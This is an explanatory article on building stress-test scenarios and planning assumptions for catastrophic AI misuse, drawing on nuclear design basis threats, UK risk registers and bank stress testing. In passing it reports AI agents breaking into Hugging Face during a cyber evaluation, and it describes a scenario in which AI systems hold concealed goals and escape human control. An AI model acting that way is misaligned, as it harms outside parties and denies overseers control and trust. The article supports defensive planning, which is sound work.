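# Designing stress-test scenarios for catastrophic AI misuse

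## What is a stress-test scenario, and what is a planning assumption?

A stress-test scenario is a deliberately severe but credible course of events that planners use to find out where a plan or defence fails. Bank supervisors use such scenarios to see which banks would run short of capital in a deep recession, and emergency planners use them for floods and epidemics. A planning assumption is a statement that planners agree to treat as true while they plan, such as "there are four attackers" or "there will be two days' warning". Every stress-test scenario contains a set of planning assumptions, and these largely determine which weaknesses the test can reveal, because almost any defence will pass if the assumed attacker is clumsy enough.

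Catastrophic AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to kill or injure large numbers of people, or to shut down services that a population depends on, such as water, electricity or hospitals. Flood planners can work from decades of river levels, but people planning against AI misuse have very little comparable data, and the tools an attacker could use change from month to month. They therefore largely have to choose the attacker's attributes themselves, and they need to give reasons that another person can check.

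### From threat assessment to test

Suppose a water utility serves 300,000 people. Its security staff begin with a threat assessment, which evaluates the motives, intentions and capabilities of possible attackers based on the available evidence. They conclude that a small political group has talked about harming the town but has no engineers. They also note that AI models can now do some of the work that the group would once have needed a specialist to do.

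The staff write a scenario from this. On a holiday weekend, the group uses an AI model to get into the utility's control network, and the operators can no longer trust their instruments. The staff need to know who attacks, in what stages and how fast, but they don't need to know how the intrusion works, so the scenario leaves that out.

Next they write down the planning assumptions, which are everything the story takes for granted. Three people take part, and none has worked at a water plant. They have a few thousand dollars and a model that anyone can download. Unsafe water reaches customers six hours after the first sign of trouble.

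The six hours set a protective requirement. The crew must notice the intrusion, disconnect the control network and get the plant running by hand in less than six hours, even on a holiday and with whoever happens to be on call. To test this, the managers call the crew in without notice one Sunday and time them. If the crew need nine hours, the plan has failed, and the managers know they must cut the response time by more than three hours.

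At that point somebody will probably suggest that six hours was too pessimistic, which is a good reason to write down the assumption and the evidence for it beforehand. Nuclear security planners do this formally with a design basis threat, a defined set of attacker attributes that they design and evaluate protection against. The chain also shows where to apply new evidence. If better AI cuts the six hours to one, the utility has to rethink its staffing and run the test again, even though the group's motives have not changed.

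### Where catastrophe begins

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

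The casualty count alone does not meet the definition. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

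The legislature excluded risks posed by information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model of this type. That exclusion is close to the idea of uplift, which is how much using AI increases an attacker's speed, scale or chance of success compared with the other tools available.

This definition may exclude attacks that a planner should consider. Suppose the group in the water example uses a model at every stage, but one of its members reads each output and decides what to do next, and 60 people die. On a plain reading, the case passes the casualty threshold but may still fall outside the definition because a human supervised the cyberattack throughout. A week without water might also fall outside it if nobody is seriously injured and the cost is mainly lost trade. These gaps make the definition a poor guide to what a utility should withstand, though they are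 not flaws in a law about what developers must disclose.

The figure of 50 is also a convention. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended bill text from the New York State Senate replaces this with California's wording and its figure of 50, halving the casualty threshold. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the provision that requires this does not list the casualty figure.

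AI companies define catastrophe quite differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sets a threshold of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. California also counts serious injuries. OpenAI notes in the framework that its older, voluntary policy may define catastrophe differently. The April 2025 version of that policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is revising the document.

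Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than the statutory definitions, and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. For novel chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each capability threshold at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so.

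An attack that kills 60 people could therefore count as catastrophic under California law and still fall far below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. Whoever writes a scenario has to say which threshold they are using and why. They also have to choose how far beyond it the scenario should go. For this, national planners often rely on a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

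### Harm that somebody intends

Misuse requires a person who wants the harm. An AI system can also do damage that its operator neither wanted nor expected, and developers mostly treat the two separately. Google defines misuse by the presence of threat actors, who exploit an available model or one they have stolen. Another part of its framework covers misalignment, which is roughly a model acting on aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic has a separate entry for misaligned systems that could carry out sabotage, and OpenAI lists loss of control as its own category, alongside cyber offence and weapons.

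California's legislators did not separate malicious uses from malfunctions in this way. Their findings mention both, and the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks seems to apply whether a person ordered the attack or the model began it unprompted.

The Hugging Face breach in the title of Constantin's article is an example of unintended harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their cyber skills. In a threat assessment for misuse, a planner can ask what the attacker wants, what the attacker can afford and whether an identity check would turn the attacker away. Those questions have no useful answer when the operator is as surprised as the victim. Limits on what the system can reach and a reliable way to stop it help in such cases.

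The difference matters a great deal to developers and governments, who decide what to prevent, but it may hardly matter at the water plant, where the crew have to switch to manual control either way. Some cases fall in between, as when a person sends AI agents against one target and the agents go on to attack others that the person never chose. It seems sensible to count this as misuse, because a person set out to do harm, and to record the spread as a separate planning assumption. An automated attacker, meaning an attack in which AI agents choose and carry out most steps, also counts as misuse if a person launched it to hurt people.

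### Forecasts, risk estimates and exploratory scenarios

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event. The water utility's scenario has neither, so it is not wrong if the holiday attack never happens. A risk estimate combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. OpenAI, for instance, estimates both severity and probability for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The utility needs such an estimate before it decides how much to spend, and it cannot get one from the scenario. In a red-team exercise, a group plays the attacker, within agreed rules, to test a system, a plan or an assumption. The group may well start from a stress-test scenario.

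Exploratory scenarios are easier to confuse with stress-test scenarios, because governments use the term "stress-testing" for both. An exploratory scenario describes a whole future world so that people can ask how their policies would fare in it. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but powerful models and malicious use spread widely. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Workers stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while large numbers lose their jobs in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at nearly every cognitive task and have concealed goals of their own.

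More than 70 experts worked on the first set of scenarios, in 2023, which introduced the method. The Office picked five uncertainties that were both important and hard to predict, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. For the 2026 edition, the Office split off labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the narratives.

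The scenarios are meant to give departments a common baseline. The Office assigns them no likelihoods and says they are not predictions. It also leaves out any intervention by the UK government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six uses that the Office recommends, including checking where a plan fails in each future. The Office also recommends "backcasting", in which a team picks a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Backcasting does not suit a catastrophic scenario, such as a contaminated water supply, because it starts from an outcome the team wants.

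The narratives refer to hostile states and malicious actors but do not specify an attacker's head count, budget or timetable. The most likely reason is that the Government Office for Science wanted scenarios that every policy area could use. It scores security on a single five-point axis that covers both malicious use and AI systems that escape human control, so a utility cannot tell from the score whether to expect three attackers or thirty. The Office encourages policy teams to write their own, more specific stress-test narratives from the common baseline.

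Teams that do so can still learn something from the five worlds. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest possible score for AI capability, but defenders generally keep pace with attackers in Slow Burn and fall behind in Open Frontier. This is partly because Open Frontier has the top score for how widely AI is available, and the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, has narrowed significantly. A planner who asked only how capable AI would be in 2030 could get the outlook for misuse badly wrong.

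### Who writes the scenarios

Governments write stress-test scenarios to decide what to stockpile, which agency should respond and what to require of private companies. Infrastructure operators have narrower questions, such as which systems to isolate and how many people to keep on call. AI developers have to decide whether to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards (measures that prevent or detect harmful use, such as refusal training, monitoring or account vetting). OpenAI commits to holding back any model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures reduce that risk enough. Insurers need to know how much cover they can sell, at what price, and whether one attack could lead many customers to claim at once.

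A scenario that helps with one of these decisions may be of little use for another. The holiday attack on the water plant has a single victim, so an insurer would learn little from it. The insurer would want to know how many other utilities run the same control software.

### The four groups of assumptions

Whoever the author is, most of the assumptions about the attacker fall into four groups: capability, resources, access and speed.

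Capability is what the attacker can do with the help of AI, and it has advanced quickly. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step.

Resources are the people, money, equipment and materials available to the attacker. Anthropic is unusually specific about them. For known chemical and biological weapons, it considers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and for novel weapons, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. The worry with novel weapons is that a model could replace a specialist the team lacks, one of only a few hundred in the world, so that the model's capability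 makes up for the missing resource.

Access is how the attacker gets hold of the AI, which may be through a public service, a downloaded model or stolen weights (a model's trained parameters). According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit security flaws and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. A planner who assumes the attacker has this model has to explain how the attacker got it.

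Speed covers how long each stage of the attack takes and how much warning the defenders get. The middle tier of OpenAI's scale for cyber offence includes models that can run either a long, stealthy campaign or a short, aggressive one. A long campaign might give the water utility weeks to notice something odd, while a short one could be over before the day shift arrives.

These assumptions depend on one another. Suppose the utility's staff change one line, giving the group a stolen frontier model instead of one that anyone can download. The group's lack of engineers then matters less, and the six hours may be too generous. The staff would have to recheck the whole list.

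## How do nuclear security planners define the attacker they must withstand?

The water utility's staff need an order in which to make their assumptions, so that they know what to recheck when one changes. Nuclear security planners have the most fully documented method for this. They write a description of the attacker, called a design basis threat, before anyone designs a fence or an alarm. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013) traces the American version to the 1970s and to a practice in reactor safety, where engineers had to design a plant to survive one postulated accident. Safety engineers later added estimates of how likely each accident was, but security planners mostly did not do the same for attacks, so a design basis threat usually has no probability attached.

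The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the current international guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, in 2021. The guide is not binding, but it recommends that states consider a design basis threat wherever theft or sabotage could have severe consequences. The operator receives this description of the attacker and designs defences to match. For less dangerous sites, the regulator can work from a simpler description and tell operators which measures to install, without sharing the threat information.

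The IAEA suggests considering the fuller method for some lower-consequence sites too, such as when threat data are too sparse to be reliable or when there is a highly capable group whose intentions are unknown. People who plan against AI misuse usually face one or both of these problems.

### What planners record about an attacker

Planning starts with a national threat assessment, for which the IAEA lists twenty attributes to consider for each possible attacker. Some describe the attackers' motivation, intentions, persistence and dedication, including whether they would risk their own lives. Others cover resources such as weapons, explosives, tools, vehicles and funding. The number of attackers includes the people who coordinate and support the attack as well as those who carry it out. Planners also consider the attackers' skills in planning, engineering and computing, and their knowledge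 of the particular target. Finally, they consider who might help, from local sympathisers to insiders, meaning people with authorised access to the site or its computers.

Planners will rarely have data for every item. The IAEA still wants them to consider possible technological developments and credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, because a defence designed only for known threats might fail against future ones. The same reasoning applies to AI, where planners who waited for a demonstrated attack would be unprepared for the first one.

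### Five tasks and three rules

The competent authority, a government body that the state puts in charge, turns the assessment into a design basis threat in five tasks. It screens the threats, collates their attributes, adjusts those attributes for policy, tailors them to the facility and finalises the result.

In the screening, planners first identify the targets where an attack could have unacceptable consequences. They may then drop any attacker who could not manage such an attack, but they must not count the defences already in place when judging this. Suppose the water utility's staff crossed the three-person group off their list because the plant's control network has no connection to the internet. A year later, a manager looking for savings notices that no attacker on the list would attack over the internet, and connects the network so that contractors can work remotely. The IAEA's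 reason for the rule is essentially that an operator might remove a measure if the defined threat includes nothing that the measure is needed to stop. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dropping amateurs from its list because its model refuses their requests, and later relaxing the refusals because the list includes no amateurs.

Planners next ask whether each capable attacker has a motive or an intention to attack. They may drop an attacker that seems to have neither, but the IAEA urges caution when the attacker is highly capable. It asks planners to check whether the apparent motive is inconsistent with the harm, and whether the evidence about motive is reliable enough. This caution is sensible because intentions are hard to observe and can change faster than an attacker's arsenal. Planners must also record why they dropped an attacker and reconsider if new information undermines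 the reason.

AI is likely to make this second check more important. When a model can supply missing skills, more groups pass the capability test, so planners have to rely more on their judgments of motive, for which the evidence is usually weaker.

Collating means sorting the remaining attackers into types and writing one description for each. Attributes define each type, and labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals" are only for convenience. Each description must combine attributes that could realistically occur together in one attacker. An attacker with the numbers of a militia, the secrecy of a lone attacker and the skills of a state laboratory would be unrealistic, because a group that large would struggle to stay that secret. An operator who prepared for such an attacker would waste money.

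People judge which combinations of attacker traits are realistic from experience with human groups. Three attackers with specialist skills but no training would once have looked like a mistake. With a capable AI model, that may be the group to plan for, so planners should keep requiring realistic combinations but recheck which ones they count as realistic.

In the policy adjustment, planners may raise the assumed attacker's capabilities to allow for poor data, to keep the defences useful as the threat evolves, or to include attributes they have little or no intelligence about. They may lower them after comparing the cost of protection with the harm it would prevent, and with the cost of protecting other dangerous sites such as chemical stores. The IAEA also allows a state to design a new facility against a stronger attacker than current evidence supports, because upgrades are expensive once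 the facility is running.

The description of the attacker is tailored to the site's location, its operations and any specific local threats. The authority considers comments from other agencies and affected parties, including operators, before making the final decision itself. The attacker it chooses falls below a capability limit, above which the state rather than the operator has the main responsibility.

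### From attributes to attack scenarios

A design basis threat describes the attacker but not the attack. Where operators design their own defences, each works with the regulator to write credible attack scenarios. These should cover every credible combination of the attacker's attributes, including insiders working with outsiders and cyber-attacks combined with physical ones.

Each scenario needs to specify the likely pathways to the target and the penetration times, meaning how long the attacker takes to get past each barrier with the assumed tactics. It also needs to give the probability that sensors or monitoring will detect the attacker along the way, allowing for attempts to evade them. At this stage, planners do take existing defences into account, because the scenario is meant to test them.

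The attacker's attributes determine most of these values. Power tools shorten the time needed to get through a steel door. An insider who can silence an alarm lowers the chance of detection there, and knowledge of the layout lets the attackers pick a better pathway. If planners change an attribute without updating the times and probabilities, the scenario no longer describes the attacker they defined.

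The IAEA considers a cyber-attack alone very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material. But such an attack could weaken the measures that detect, delay or respond to intruders, or degrade the plant's safety functions. The difficulty of removing material by cyber-attack offers little reassurance for the water utility, because its attackers don't need to remove anything.

### The two American design basis threats

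The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants in the United States, requires plants to defend "with high assurance" against two design basis threats. According to NRC's *Threat Assessment*, one covers radiological sabotage, and the other covers theft or diversion of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. Both have been in the regulations since 1979. Plants base their site-specific defensive strategies on these threats, as NRC (2007) explained when it last rewrote the definitions.

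The public text, in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, is nearly the same for both. The attackers are well trained, perhaps by a military, and willing to kill or be killed. They can attack as one group or several, through one entry point or many. They have automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water. Insiders may give them information or join the violence. The text also includes an internal threat and vehicle bombs on land and water.

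The last entry reads, in full, "A cyber attack." The eCFR text doesn't describe the attacker's skill, tools, numbers or patience. The commission added the entry deliberately. In *Chairman Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*, Klein, the NRC's chairman at the time, fully supported making cyber attack an explicit element. Most of the NRC's threat analysis is not public, so a fuller description may well exist. But an outsider who wants to borrow the American practice will find a detailed description of armed attackers and almost nothing about hackers.

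The assumed number of attackers is also secret, but some of its history is public. Before September 11, 2001, according to Kirkham and Kuperman, the NRC assumed a single team of three, helped by an insider who passed on information but took no part in the attack. The figure was low partly because intelligence agencies expected to detect any conspiracy of more than a few people, but they failed to detect the nineteen hijackers who attacked in four teams that day.

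The revision that followed added multiple teams and entry points, attackers prepared to die, and a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault, according to a summary of the proposed version by the US Congress's research service (CRS 2006). Press reports that Kirkham and Kuperman cite put the new number of attackers at five or six. In November 2007, eight months after the final rule, four gunmen spent 45 minutes inside the Pelindaba nuclear site in South Africa while another four tried to break in from the other side. They disabled several layers of security so easily that it suggested they had inside information. They came in two teams by two routes, as the revised text anticipates, but there were eight of them, more than the reported five or six.

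### Do costs decide how strong the attacker is?

Critics have long argued that the NRC bases its assumed attacker on what the industry can afford to defend against. The best evidence comes from Kirkham and Kuperman, who report that intelligence staff proposed including rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre sniper rifles, and that the NRC removed both after hearing from the industry. It also reduced the size of the vehicle bomb, which the industry had said would not be "reasonable or practical" to defend against. The Department of Energy, which guards nuclear weapons material, kept both weapons in its own definition of the attacker and reportedly assumed a force three times as large as the NRC's.

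*GAO Report*, by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), makes a related complaint about two private fuel plants authorised to hold 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. The plants had the same sort of material as the government's weapons sites but prepared for about half as many attackers. POGO quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as finding that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appeared to follow what "the nuclear industry considered feasible to defend against".

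The industry's trade association responded that reactor containments already withstand rocket-propelled grenades. Kirkham and Kuperman reply that attackers could use the grenades to get into the plant, and that if plants could already cope, the NRC had no reason to delete the weapon. On the number of attackers, the association argued that September 11 was four separate attacks by small teams. This argument is weak because the same organisation planned all four and could presumably have sent everyone to one place.

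The IAEA's case for policy adjustment is a better reply to the general charge. No state can protect everything against everyone, and money spent on reactors cannot also go to chemical plants or hospitals. The IAEA also expects most policy factors, such as caution about poor data and the need for public confidence, to make the assumed attacker stronger. On this view, planners may consider cost, but only after they have established what a credible attacker looks like.

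The American record falls short mainly on that last condition. If industry comments arrive while analysts are still deciding which weapons are credible, nobody can later tell whether a weapon was excluded for lack of evidence or because defending against it was too expensive. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) concluded that the process needed improvement. The NRC responded by withholding industry feedback from its threat analysts until they have given senior management an initial assessment. The GAO also recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for approving changes. Kirkham and Kuperman add that the statute bars the NRC from weighing economic cost when it ensures adequate protection of the public. They would use the same credible attacker for every site that poses a catastrophic risk, and have the government supply whatever protection the owner can't.

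The argument resumed in June 2026, when the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security rules with performance standards. The proposal followed an executive order that called for rules "responsive to credible risks". The NRC estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the announcement that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

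The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic, disagrees. In its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman says the aim is "simply to save reactor owners money". The organisation objects that owners could replace their armed guards with local police, and that security forces would no longer have to prevent some attacks that would cause worse radioactive releases than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. However, it welcomes stricter protection for certain reactor fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon. These objections concern what counts as a successful defence. A regulator can make a stress test easier by lowering the pass mark as well as by weakening the attacker, so reviewers should check both.

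Another criticism is that real attackers study the defences and adapt. If a plant strengthens its gate against vehicle bombs, the attackers may come by water. Some researchers would therefore replace the design basis threat with game theory, which treats attack and defence as moves by two players. The defender spends money to minimise the best payoff the attacker can expect from any target. That payoff depends on the chance of success, the damage and how much the attacker values the damage, and a government can hardly measure the last of these. Such models also tend to assume that attackers know the defences, which they often don't. Kirkham and Kuperman, who doubt that game theory would direct money any better, note that Al Qaeda dropped the idea of flying into a nuclear plant because its planners wrongly believed that the airspace was restricted and that the aircraft would be shot down.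 A simpler way to meet the objection is to ask, after each new defence, where the same attacker would go next.

### Filling in the table for an attacker who uses AI

The IAEA guide ends with a model design basis threat, a table in which planners fill in each attribute for an armed and an unarmed attacker. Its separate rows for physical and cyber attributes give the cyber attacker far more space than the American regulation does. The table below fills in the unarmed column for the group from the water example, which has a downloaded AI model. "Open" marks a row with no obvious entry.

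| Row in the IAEA table | Entry for the water-plant group | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or sabotage | Sabotage | Clear |
| Number | Three people, plus as many AI agents as they can run | Open |
| Funding | Low | Clear |
| Insider support | None | Clear |
| Tactics | Stealth | Clear |
| Planning skills | Little of their own; unknown with the model's help | Open |
| Willingness to kill | Yes | Clear |
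| Willingness to die | No; nobody goes near the plant | Clear |
| Physical pathway, tools and skills | None; the attack is remote | Clear |
| Software tools | Whatever the model can find, adapt or write | Open |
| Cyber expertise | None of their own; depends on the model | Open |
| Hardware tools | Ordinary computers, perhaps with rented computing power | Clear |
| Influence over the supply chain | No | Clear |
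| Persistence | The people may lose interest; the software will not tire | Open |
| Contributing insider | None | Clear |

The row for the number of attackers used to indicate both how much they could do at once and how likely they were to be caught while preparing. The NRC's old figure of three was based on the second, since large conspiracies are easier to detect. Three people running many AI agents are still a small conspiracy, but their number no longer limits how much work they can do. The utility could split the row into one entry for people and another for tasks under way at the same time.

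Older cyber threat models also rely on headcount. In *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities*, Li, Rowland and Hewes reproduce a matrix that ranks attackers partly by time and technical staff. Attackers at the top level have hundreds of specialists and years or decades to work, while those at the bottom have a handful of people and a few days or weeks. Li, Rowland and Hewes warned in 2020, before today's AI agents, that ready-made malicious software was lowering the skill and commitment an attacker needed.

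Li and colleagues propose ranking attackers by knowledge instead. The least capable know ordinary information technology and mostly cause systems to fail. The next tier also knows industrial control systems and can make equipment malfunction visibly. The most capable also understand the particular plant, including its control logic and normal operating ranges, and can falsify what the operators see. They regard the need for this knowledge of the physical process as the main barrier to the worst outcomes.

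In the water utility's scenario, operators can no longer trust their instruments. According to the ranking, this kind of harm requires the most knowledge, yet none of the attackers has ever worked at a water plant. A model might supply general knowledge of control systems, but it is less likely to know how this plant is set up. Under the rule about credible combinations, the staff must either explain where the attackers got that information, perhaps from a leaked document or a talkative contractor, or choose a less demanding kind of harm. The expertise row therefore also needs two entries, one for general skill and one for knowledge of the site.

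The table has no row for two of the utility's assumptions. The first is how the attackers got their model and whether its safeguards still work. The second is speed, because in the IAEA method planners add times only later, when they write the scenarios. They can estimate human attackers' times from the tools and skills already in the table, but AI agents with the same skills could take hours or minutes, so the utility has to set their speed separately.

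## How severe should a scenario be?

The water utility's staff have a description of their attackers, but they still have to decide how severe the attack will be. They assumed six hours between the first sign of trouble and unsafe water. The same three people with the same model might cut that to one hour, or attack ten utilities on the same day. The crew will pass and learn nothing if the scenario is too mild, and managers will probably dismiss it as unrealistic if no crew could cope with it.

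Emergency planners and bank supervisors both have rules for choosing a level of severity in between. The rules differ mainly in how much they depend on knowing the probability of an attack, which is what people planning against AI misuse know least about.

### The reasonable worst case

The British government writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for every entry in its National Risk Register, the public version of an internal assessment of threats to the country. The 2026 edition has 87 risks, plus eight linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) gives examples of the severity that planners assume. In one, river flooding lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In another, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen makes half the population ill.

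The rule excludes highly unlikely versions of a risk, but a risk that is itself unlikely can still be included. A total failure of the electricity network is on the register even though it is very improbable. The guide has no numerical cut-off for when a version is too unlikely to include, so planners use their judgment, which panels of experts from industry, charities, academia and local bodies then challenge.

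Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied the 2023 edition, likelihood means the chance that the reasonable worst case happens at least once within a set period. The 2026 edition uses the same bands:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
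| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

Each step up the scale means the event is roughly five times as likely. For floods and accidents, officials estimate the percentage from data and modelling. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets. They also give each score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it.

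The British calculation includes vulnerability because officials want to know how likely a successful attack is today. If a utility dropped an attacker from its own list because of a low British score, it would therefore break the nuclear planners' rule against counting existing defences.

The period is five years for natural hazards and accidents but only two years for attacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. A 5% chance is about 2.5% a year over two years, but about 1% a year over five. An attack and a flood with the same percentage can therefore look equally likely on the official chart, even though the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

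AI also changes so quickly that capability, one of the three things officials weigh, could change several times in two years. A planner who borrows the British method would do well to keep the two-year window for the score but recheck the capability estimate more often.

The UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method, but the officials responsible for each sudden emergency on the register must show how AI and other chronic risks contribute to it. The government says that AI can automate the launching of cyber attacks, make them faster and more efficient, and lower the barrier to entry. The guide doesn't estimate how much faster attacks could become or how far the barrier could fall, so a planner has to find those figures elsewhere.

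The 2026 edition has a new entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, reflecting reported attacks on the sector. The government also raised the impact score for losing drinking water to 5, the highest, after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than expected. If an outage affects hundreds of thousands of customers, or lasts for weeks or months, the standard response may be overwhelmed and officials might consider evacuating people. The utility in the example serves 300,000 people, so its staff could reasonably set the severity at the point where they can no longer count on outside help. They could defend that choice without knowing the probability of an attack.

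### Severe but plausible

Bank supervisors usually ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", which sounds much like the British rule. This standard is easy to misapply. In 2009, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, reviewed how banks had tested themselves before the financial crisis. It found that most had chosen moderate shocks, which typically produced losses no larger than one quarter's earnings. Boards and senior managers had often regarded anything more extreme as implausible.

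This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A shock on the scale of 2008 was outside the experience of most people involved, and a harsher test would have meant holding more capital. The managers of a water utility are in the same position when they decide whether six hours is too pessimistic.

The US Federal Reserve dealt with this partly by adopting a formula. Under its 2013 policy statement on scenario design, unemployment in the most severe scenario typically rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, as it did in severe American recessions. If that would leave unemployment below 10%, the scenario raises it to at least 10%. So banks face a rise of 3 to 5 points when unemployment starts at 7%, but at least 6 points when it starts at 4%. This makes the test harder when the economy is doing well, which is when bankers are most likely to think a crash is implausible.

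Planners against AI misuse have no comparable record to take numbers from, but they can copy the practice of setting a rule before anyone knows what it will cost. The utility might decide, for example, always to assume an attack twice as fast as the fastest one demonstrated on similar equipment. The factor of two is arbitrary, but because the staff would have agreed on it in advance, a manager who disliked the resulting bill would have to argue against the rule rather than quietly shave an hour or two off the scenario.

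### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from an outcome such as insolvency and asks what events could lead to it. This avoids much of the argument about plausibility. The Basel Committee recommended the method in its 2009 principles, and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, made many firms adopt it soon afterwards.

The water utility's staff would first define failure as unsafe water reaching customers before the crew has the plant running by hand. They know from the Sunday drill that the crew needs nine hours to do this. Any attack that gets unsafe water to customers in less than nine hours therefore defeats the plan, whoever carries it out.

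They then look for conditions that would make things worse. Perhaps two of the four people on call live across a river that floods, or the instructions for manual operation are stored on the network the crew has just disconnected. Perhaps the plan relies on tankers from a neighbouring utility that uses the same control software and is also under attack. The last problem might never have come up in a scenario about three people with a grudge against one town.

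The staff wait until this point to ask who could cause such a failure. The answer may change whenever a new AI model comes out, but the nine hours stay the same until the utility improves its staffing or equipment. The method therefore suits a threat whose probability is unknown and changing. The staff also know to watch for evidence that attackers can act in less than nine hours.

Every system fails under some combination of events, so a reverse stress test will always find one. The method's weakness is that it doesn't show whether that combination is worth paying to prevent. A bank could end up studying the simultaneous collapse of all its customers. Staff still have to judge how plausible the combination is, but they can do so after they have found it, when it is harder to ignore.

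### Why a detailed story is less likely

People tend to find a scenario more believable when it explains how each event leads to the next. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. On average, the second group's estimates were more than three times as high as the first group's.

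This can't be right, because every future with both events in it is also a future in which relations are suspended. Adding a condition to a story can never raise its probability.

The effect adds up quickly. Suppose the water scenario requires six things to go the attackers' way:

- they avoid attracting police attention;
- they get a capable model working;
- they learn enough about this particular plant;
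- they reach its control network;
- they make the instruments unreliable;
- the crew take too long to respond.

Give each a probability of 0.7, which most people would call likely. If the six are independent, meaning that success at one tells you nothing about the others, the probability that all of them happen is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118,

or about 12%.

The conditions are unlikely to be independent, however. A model that is good enough to find a way into the network is probably also good at interfering with the instruments. Suppose there is an even chance that the model is strong or weak. With a strong model, each condition has a probability of 0.9, and with a weak one 0.5. The average for each condition is still 0.7, but the probability of all six is now

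½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.27.

That is more than twice the first answer, even though the estimate for each step is unchanged. If the six conditions always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 70%. Conditions can also work against each other. Recruiting a contractor who knows the plant would help the group learn about it but make them easier to catch, and enough trade-offs like that could push the figure below 12%. These effects are the reason for the nuclear planners' rule that an attacker's attributes must be credible in combination.

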